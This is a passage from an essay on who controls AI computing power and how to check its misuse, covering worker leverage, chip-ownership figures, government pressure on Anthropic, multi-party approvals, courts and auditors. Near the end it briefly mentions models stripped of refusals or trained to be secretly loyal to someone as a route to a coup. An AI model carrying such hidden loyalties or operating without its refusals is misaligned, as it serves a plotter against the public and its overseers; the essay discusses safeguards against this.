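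Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves. If they went on strike, copies of Claude could keep running, but the company would lose the people who check the work. Managers would have to negotiate to get that checking back, though they could carry on for a while if they were willing to accept less oversight.

A few people have the most leverage. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that top researchers are so hard to replace that a dozen of them could force a company to negotiate by threatening to leave. Groups at two companies could also agree to refuse the same risky design, whereas antitrust law makes such deals difficult for the companies themselves. According to the post, some versions of this might be illegal. Wiblin notes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies also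 worry they will struggle to hire and keep talented people if their staff come to see them as the bad guys.

Most technology workers have much less power than top researchers. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports more than 150,000 layoffs in the industry in the first half of 2026. Astral Codex Ten predicts that top researchers will start losing their leverage as soon as 2027, if AI automates their work. The date is a guess, but it seems right that automation would weaken their position.

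For now, a small number of researchers can expose a project and perhaps delay the next model, but they can do little about a finished model that already runs on somebody's chips. Buying more chips also adds labor without adding anybody who might object. Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By the rough scaling from 16 H100s, those could match 360,000 to 7 million workers on tasks with long inputs, if the chips were used for nothing else. That is roughly 70 to 1,300 workers for each person the company employed in September.

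### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

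The companies that develop the leading models are not always the ones that own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each developer was using:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon, Google |
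| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.6 million | xAI |

So it is only partly true that whoever controls the computing power controls the labor. Anthropic's directors could not run many copies of Claude if Amazon and Google cut them off. Amazon and Google can sell access to Claude on their own cloud services, but they depend on Anthropic for the next version. Nobody designed this division of control as a safeguard, and it may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning computing power, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

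Google, Meta and SpaceX each already have both the chips and the models. Even within a company, control can be concentrated in a small group. Basu reports in *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic* that Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters.

This concentration makes a brake easy to apply. The US government could reach 71 percent of the world's AI computing power with orders to five American companies. It might need fewer orders to reach Anthropic's. A single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, equal to about 40 percent of what Anthropic used. Most or all of them were for Anthropic.

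The same few orders could also cut off an opposition party or a newspaper investigating the president, and officials could threaten a company with them to make it cooperate. The government has already punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, which put the company in much the same position as General Xu. When Anthropic would not sign a Pentagon deal without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, the Trump administration declared it a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for companies tied to adversaries. Seven other companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, accepted the Pentagon's terms.

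### Dividing the authority

One remedy, which Sastry and colleagues discuss, is to require several parties to approve a risky training run. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of agreeing to an abuse. If three approvals are enough, the abuse goes ahead about 6 percent of the time. If all five must agree, that falls to 0.03 percent, but any one of them can also block a good project.

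These numbers depend on the parties being independent. Five American companies that all obey the same government count as one party if that government is the plotter. And unless the chips themselves check for the approvals, whoever controls the building can run them without approval. In 2016, Apple refused to help the FBI break into a terrorist suspect's phone, and the FBI hired somebody else to do it before a court could hear the dispute (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). Permits that need several governments' signatures would be harder to bypass, but no AI chip has them yet. An approval rule for training would also not stop a plotter who already has a finished model.

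Bernabei and colleagues discuss an international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, which would track chips and verify what developers use them for. A government could override the agency by expelling its inspectors, as North Korea did with nuclear inspectors in 2002, but other countries would at least notice. Such an agency could also be slow to set up, as the nuclear agency took 11 years after the first American proposal in 1946.

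Courts could share the authority within one country. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model's training only by persuading a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less drastic would work. The order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin objects that this test might not cover a 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year. The limits that would make such a law hard to misuse would also make it hard to use in time. The White House could still get around the court by using export controls, which it used in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

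Outside auditors would bring back some of the human refusal, because they can object without risking a job at the company they inspect. OpenAI said in October that it was finalizing contracts with such auditors. But a company that hires its own auditors can end the contract, restrict what they see, or dismiss employees who talk to them. A law could prevent this, although Anthropic's draft would have stopped US states from requiring independent evaluations. Auditors also need access to the right information. To protect privacy, Bernabei and colleagues would let monitoring software on chips collect only a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold. An auditor with only that information would miss a coup that relied on a finished model. To catch one, auditors would have to know who is giving the model instructions, and check that nobody has removed its refusals or trained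 it to be secretly loyal to someone.

Spreading the chips among more owners would help against a plot by one company. But if 100 owners split the world's stock at the end of 2025 equally, each would still have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to match 60,000 to 1.2 million workers on long inputs. Regulators would also have to watch 100 owners instead of five, and a rich customer could still gather computing power by renting from many of them at once.

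Dividing computing power among more companies would help much less against a plot by a government, which can seize whatever is on its territory. Most AI computing power is in the United States, so dividing it this way would hardly restrain an American president. Moving chips to other countries would restrain a president, but the government of any country that received a large share could misuse it too.
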